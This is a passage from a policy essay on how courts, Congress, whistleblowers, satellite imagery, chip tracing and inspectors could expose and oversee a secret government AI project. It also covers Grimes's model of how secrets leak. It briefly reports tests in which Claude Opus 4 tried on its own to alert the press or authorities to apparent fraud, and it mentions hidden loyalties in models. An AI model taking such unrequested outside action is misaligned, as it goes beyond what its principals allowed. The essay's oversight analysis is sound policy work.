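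The British system lets courts decide cases that an American judge would have to dismiss. It also lets the government win with evidence that the other side never sees, which the American privilege normally doesn't allow. For a lawsuit over a secret AI project, the best arrangement would let a cleared advocate use secret evidence to show that officials broke the law, without letting the government use undisclosed evidence against the person suing.

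A court would need a technical expert as well as a lawyer, because many of the disputed facts would be technical. Federal judges can already appoint neutral experts. Judge Warren declined to do so in the *Progressive* case, but an AI expert could often check facts directly instead of only adding another opinion. She could run the model at the project's site, check its access logs and compare her findings with officials' sworn statements. She could probably establish who had used the model and for which tasks. It would be much harder for her to rule out a hidden loyalty in the model, which even the developers might miss.

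The expert would still need a clearance and a need to know, and under *Egan* the executive branch controls both. Officials could delay her clearance or approve only people who depend on them for work. One remedy is for the government to clear a permanent list of experts before any dispute begins and let the judge choose among them. Congress could also let the judge decide whether an expert needs particular information. *Egan* leaves some room for this, because the Court described judges as reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A president might reply that control over military secrets belongs to the commander in chief, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far Congress can limit that control.

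Advocates and experts can't help a court if nobody has standing to sue. Congress could avoid that problem by requiring a secret AI project to submit its rules for using models on Americans' data to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court every year, as the government already does for Section 702. The judges could then review those rules even if no outsider knew the project existed. A cleared advocate could argue against the government, and an expert could report on whether the project had followed the previous year's rules.

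## What the public can learn without official disclosure

Courts and congressional committees depend on officials to provide information, and freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold properly classified records. But a secret AI project leaves traces that outsiders can look for on their own, because it needs buildings, electricity and chips, and employs people who might talk.

### Data centers, power and chips

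Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centers also gives a good idea of how much outsiders can see. Its *Methodology* explains that Epoch's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans on the cooling units because a building's capacity to remove heat limits the power its chips can use. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied about 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Permits are useful because diesel generators pollute the air, so companies have to tell local authorities how many they plan to install.

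Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of a site's computing power supply to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A site that it puts at 300 megawatts therefore probably has between about 210 and 420. Errors can be larger if researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI also notes that data centers on average draw only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity.

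The database's coverage is a bigger problem than its accuracy. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the missing capacity is in smaller sites, and many countries publish few permits, so capacity missing from the database is not necessarily secret.

Satellite images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding new sites or monitoring finished ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. They can also show that an official account is false. In April 2025 a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures of a data center were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. That same month, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site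 in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, but the company had permission for only 15.

Outsiders can search satellite images for undisclosed data centers, but they are likely to miss small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because a site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. An automated search found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. The limit rests on that one analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

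A government would have several ways to hide a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, so a site might not need the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites would probably catch an underwater site during construction or maintenance. Disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier. Officials could also restrict access to satellite images. In October 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial satellite pictures of Afghanistan. It could not buy exclusive rights to the free but blurrier images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which Epoch AI uses to spot newly cleared land.

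A legal exemption that keeps a site's paperwork secret can also draw attention to the site. Since 1995 presidents have exempted an Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, from hazardous-waste rules that might require it to reveal secrets. The first exemption confirmed in writing that the site existed.

Chip sales give a separate estimate of how large a hidden project could be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the rest probably belong to companies that researchers could also identify, but roughly a million chips have no known owner. If these were all H100s, they would need about 1.3 gigawatts of power. Nothing suggests that they are in one place, but the figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden project that used no chips owned by a known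 company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that suppliers of other specialized equipment might also reveal a site.

Physical evidence could reveal some projects that Congress might miss in the budget. Epoch AI puts the cost of an AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a secret project with $10.7 billion a year, the amount that could plausibly be hidden in the defense budget, could build about 360 megawatts in its first year. That is 36 times the size below which sites become hard to find.

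### Secret work at a known site

All of this evidence is most useful when a government builds its own data center. If an agency uses a company's data center instead, outsiders may be able to study the building without learning about the project inside it. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because AI companies often keep their rental deals secret.

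Suppose an agency took over a tenth of a one-gigawatt commercial site. That 100 megawatts could run about 77,000 H100s, enough for a substantial project. The company would not need to install any extra fans, and if it added capacity to make up for the loss, the change would be well within Epoch AI's margin of error. The public would know that the site existed and roughly how large it was, but not that it housed a secret project.

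Even when the government acknowledges a secret site, the public learns little about what the site can do. The NSA openly built a large data center at Bluffdale, Utah. Before it was finished, outsiders knew it would cost about $1.5 billion and use 65 megawatts, but their estimates of how much data it could store differed by a factor of roughly 100,000.

Estimating the capability of AI models is harder, because it depends on chip type and training methods as well as power. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner is known to buy, which would not work for a secret buyer. And if the hypothetical company's new training method made its models twice as capable, satellite images would not reveal the improvement.

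Nuclear weapons tests are easier to detect than AI tests because a nuclear explosion leaves evidence outside the country that carries it out. Days after the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, and scientists could tell that it came from a plutonium bomb. Testing an AI model inside a data center leaves no comparable trace. Outsiders might learn what the model can do only when someone uses it, and even then the victim of a skilled computer break-in might not realize that an AI model was involved. Aerial photographs of the data center also don't show who gives the model its instructions.

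### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Outsiders can also learn from what stops being published. Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In early 1942, then an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to his discovery. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

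Flyorov was right, but his letter was only one reason Moscow began a project later that year. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research. He could have been wrong, because the war had moved many American physicists to radar, which would explain some of the silence even if there were no bomb project. His inference was strong because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and many well-known researchers had stopped publishing on it at the same time.

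Silence is evidence of a secret project only to the extent that it would be unlikely without one. Suppose an observer initially sees a 10 percent chance of a secret project and is certain that such a project would cause silence. If the chance of silence without a project were only 5 percent, silence should raise the observer's estimate from 10 to about 69 percent. If that chance were 90 percent, the estimate should rise only to about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but the first case is like fission research in 1942 and the second is more like research at AI companies today. The leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a missing paper is little evidence of a secret project. The public learned of the 2026 cryptography pause from reporters' sources, not from a gap in the journals, months after the private discussions had begun.

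Someone trying to repeat Flyorov's inference today would do better to track where researchers work. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. If dozens of them left universities and companies within a few months and would not say where they were going, their colleagues would notice. This method would work for the project Aschenbrenner described, in which researchers move to a secure site. It would not work if a company gave secret work to its existing staff, because they would keep their employer, office and job title.

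### The Espionage Act and official channels

Insiders are the most likely source of information about capability and control, because they use the models and know who gives the orders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that whistleblowers could expose a project even if it spread its chips over many sites too small for satellites to find.

Insiders who leaked classified AI work would take a serious legal risk. The Espionage Act predates the modern classification system, and its main disclosure section covers information "relating to the national defense" whether or not it is classified. Prosecutors need not prove that a leaker wanted to harm the country, and judges have generally not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for giving a news site one classified report on Russian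 election hacking. A separate section punishes anyone who discloses or publishes classified information about codes and code-breaking, which would be relevant to AI work on cryptography.

Cleared staff can legally report wrongdoing through official channels. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. Employees can also contact the committees directly, but they must first notify the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions on protecting secrets.

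In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to report Donald Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers had advised that it was not an urgent concern under the law. Congress eventually got the complaint, but only because the inspector general was willing to tell the committees that it existed.

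The procedure would work poorly for an AI project's staff in some cases. An urgent concern must involve a serious abuse, a violation of law or something similar, and the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If an engineer thought that a lawful training run was reckless, or that too few people controlled the model, officials might consider this a policy disagreement. Intelligence staff who suffer retaliation can generally appeal only to inspectors general, not to a court. Staff also can't use these channels to inform the public. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained to inspectors general and to Congress about a wasteful surveillance program before he spoke to a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but he had already lost his career.

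### Whistleblower bills for AI companies

Employees of a private AI company with no government contract usually face no risk under the Espionage Act, but they have signed confidentiality agreements and may have no legal protection if they speak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity because he would not promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most laws that protect private employees cover reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's law on frontier AI also covers reports about legal conduct, but only for risks of catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

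The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Republican Chuck Grassley with bipartisan support, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own company, and employees who faced retaliation could win back their jobs and double their lost pay. The bill had not left committee by early June 2026. Later that month, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader bill on contractor whistleblowers was on the House's schedule on 30 November, according to Newsroom America.

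The AI bill would help most in the situation the NSA's requests created in 2026, when companies agreed to secrecy and their staff had to comply. It would help much less on a classified project, because courts generally cannot restore a security clearance. A court could order a company to reinstate an engineer, but she might still not be allowed into the building.

Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But that money comes from companies that broke the law. A secret government project would pay no fine, so Congress would have to fund the rewards and persuade the project's staff that the government would pay them for exposing its own secrets.

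### A model of how secrets leak

People often argue that a large secret project could not last because someone would talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to quantify this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He was mainly interested in whether thousands of scientists could be hiding the truth about vaccines or the moon landings, but the mathematics applies to any secret.

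The model assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If *N* people know, the chance that none of them exposes it that year is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Grimes used the chance that at least one person does as the yearly rate of leaks. The probability that the secret is out after *t* years is then:

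L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

Here *N(s)* is the number of people who know at time *s*. If that number stays constant, the formula becomes simpler:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the NSA's surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the NSA, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 over six years, which gave the lowest value, about four in a million per person per year.

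With that value, an AI project known to 100,000 people has a yearly leak rate of about 0.336 and a 96.5 percent probability of leaking within ten years. For a project known to 1,000 people, the yearly rate is about 0.0041 and the ten-year probability is only 4 percent. The FBI case gives a value of *p* that is 60 times higher, at which the smaller project would probably leak too.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in ten years, lowest estimate of *p* | Chance of a leak in ten years, highest estimate of *p* |
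|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96.5 percent | More than 99.9 percent |
| 10,000 | 33 percent | More than 99.9 percent |
| 1,000 | 4 percent | 89 percent |
| 100 | 0.4 percent | 21 percent |

The original paper used the simpler formula even when the number of people changed over time. Three days after publication, a reader writing as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of the paper's curves therefore went down, which would mean a leaked secret could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published that March, replaced the equation with the first formula above. The error did not affect results for a constant number of people.

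A smaller oddity is that the model uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the expected number of leaks that year, so the expected number can never exceed one, however many people know the secret. Using the actual expected number would raise the figure for 100,000 people from 96.5 to 98.3 percent and leave the figure for 1,000 at 4 percent.

The assumptions matter much more than the algebra. Three cases are too few to establish a typical leak rate, as another reader objected, especially when one differs so much from the other two. All three secrets also came out, and Grimes concedes that this could make *p* too high, since nobody can count the secrets that people kept. But he also chose large numbers for the people involved, which makes *p* too low, because most NSA employees knew nothing about the program that Edward Snowden exposed. Nobody knows which error is larger.

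Not every leak makes a secret public. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall told the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb, but the American public learned nothing from it. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published an article about a secret government town in New Mexico under J. Robert Oppenheimer and guessed at what the scientists there were making. General Groves was furious, but other newspapers did not follow up, and the bomb stayed secret from the public.

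The Manhattan Project also shows how much the estimated chance of exposure depends on how many people are counted as knowing the secret. If all of the roughly 120,000 people at its sites had known its purpose for three years, the model with Grimes's lowest *p* would give a 69 percent chance of exposure, compared with about 1 percent if only 1,000 had known. The need-to-know rule can therefore protect a secret much better than threats of punishment. It also makes the model hard to apply to a suspected AI project, since outsiders would have to guess how many people knew.

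### When AI replaces the staff

AI already does much of the work at leading AI companies, and a future project might need very few people, which would make a leak much less likely under Grimes's model.

A project cannot get this benefit by replacing its staff with AI, because former staff still know the secret. Suppose that 10,000 people know about a project and that half of those remaining leave each year as AI takes over their work. If they forgot everything when they left, the corrected formula would give about a 6 percent chance of a leak over ten years. Because they remember, the chance stays at 33 percent or more, and some of them may now have a grievance. Automation protects secrecy mainly in projects that never tell many people. AI companies already have thousands of employees who know how their models work, though not necessarily what a government does with them.

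AI systems might also leak. In 2025 Anthropic reported that in some tests its Claude Opus 4 model tried to alert the press or the authorities to apparent fraud, when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. A secret project would try to train such behavior out of its models and would probably keep them off the internet. In the mathematical model of leaks, people decide independently of each other, but thousands of copies of one AI model have the same training and would tend to react in the same way. Adding copies would therefore raise the chance of a leak much less than adding people would.

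A project with few human staff would have fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer colleagues to notice that something was wrong. It would also leave fewer outward signs, such as people moving to a new town or résumés with unexplained gaps. It would still need chips and electricity, perhaps more than a project with a larger staff, so outsiders would depend more on physical evidence, which reveals the least about capability and control.

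### Published totals, deadlines and inspectors

The government could publish a yearly total of the computing power its classified AI work uses, including work in companies' data centers. It could calculate the total using a system Belfield suggests, in which large data centers regularly give auditors anonymized reports on how their chips are used, and inspections check the reports. The total would make up for the main weakness of satellite images, which cannot show how a company divides a site among its users.

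The United States set a good precedent with nuclear weapons in May 2010, when it announced that it had 5,113 warheads in its stockpile, a number it had long kept secret, without revealing how any of them worked. But the disclosure was voluntary, and the first Trump administration stopped releasing the figure in 2019 before the Biden administration resumed in 2021. A published total for an AI project would be more dependable if Congress required it by law, as it does for intelligence spending. Rivals would learn fairly little from it, since they can already estimate the size of large sites with their own satellites. The public would learn the project's size but not what its models could do.

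Shorter secrecy deadlines could let the public learn what secret models can do, though only after a delay. Ordinary classified information stays secret for ten years by default, but Chinese models have never trailed American ones by more than 14 months in Epoch AI's index. If the government had to publish a model's main test results after 18 months, rivals would usually have an equally capable model by then. The weights, working attacks and other directly dangerous details could stay secret for longer. A secret project might have a longer lead than the public models in the index, so officials would need a way to request an extension, preferably from someone outside the project. The deadline would also have to apply automatically, because reviews on request are slow. It would not help if Congress passed a born-secret law for AI that copied the rules on Restricted Data, which forbid automatic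 declassification.

Neither published totals nor deadlines would let the public know who controls a model today. Inspectors with access to the model, its logs and the staff could find out. Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. International inspectors of nuclear sites compare buildings with their plans, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests similar checks for hidden rooms in data centers. Inspectors might find a highly automated project easier to monitor than one full of people, because they could search the records of AIs doing research in a way that would be illegal or intolerable with human researchers.

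Congress was considering several inspection schemes in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent organizations. The White House had separately told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long at the current pace of AI.

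Government evaluators would be a useful check on companies but a poor one on a project run by the government, because they and the project would ultimately answer to the same president. Independent inspectors would be better, though they would still need clearances from the executive branch. A right to inspect is also not enough, because it may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Routine inspections avoid this problem because no country has to accuse another.

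Inspectors of a classified AI project could publish the same facts every six months: how much computing power it used, whether its best model was stronger than any public one, how many people could give that model instructions, and whether anyone had denied the inspectors access. None of these facts would reveal a training method or a weakness in another country's defenses. A regular schedule would also give the public reason to ask why if a report failed to appear on time, just as Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the missing papers because he knew that physicists normally published them.
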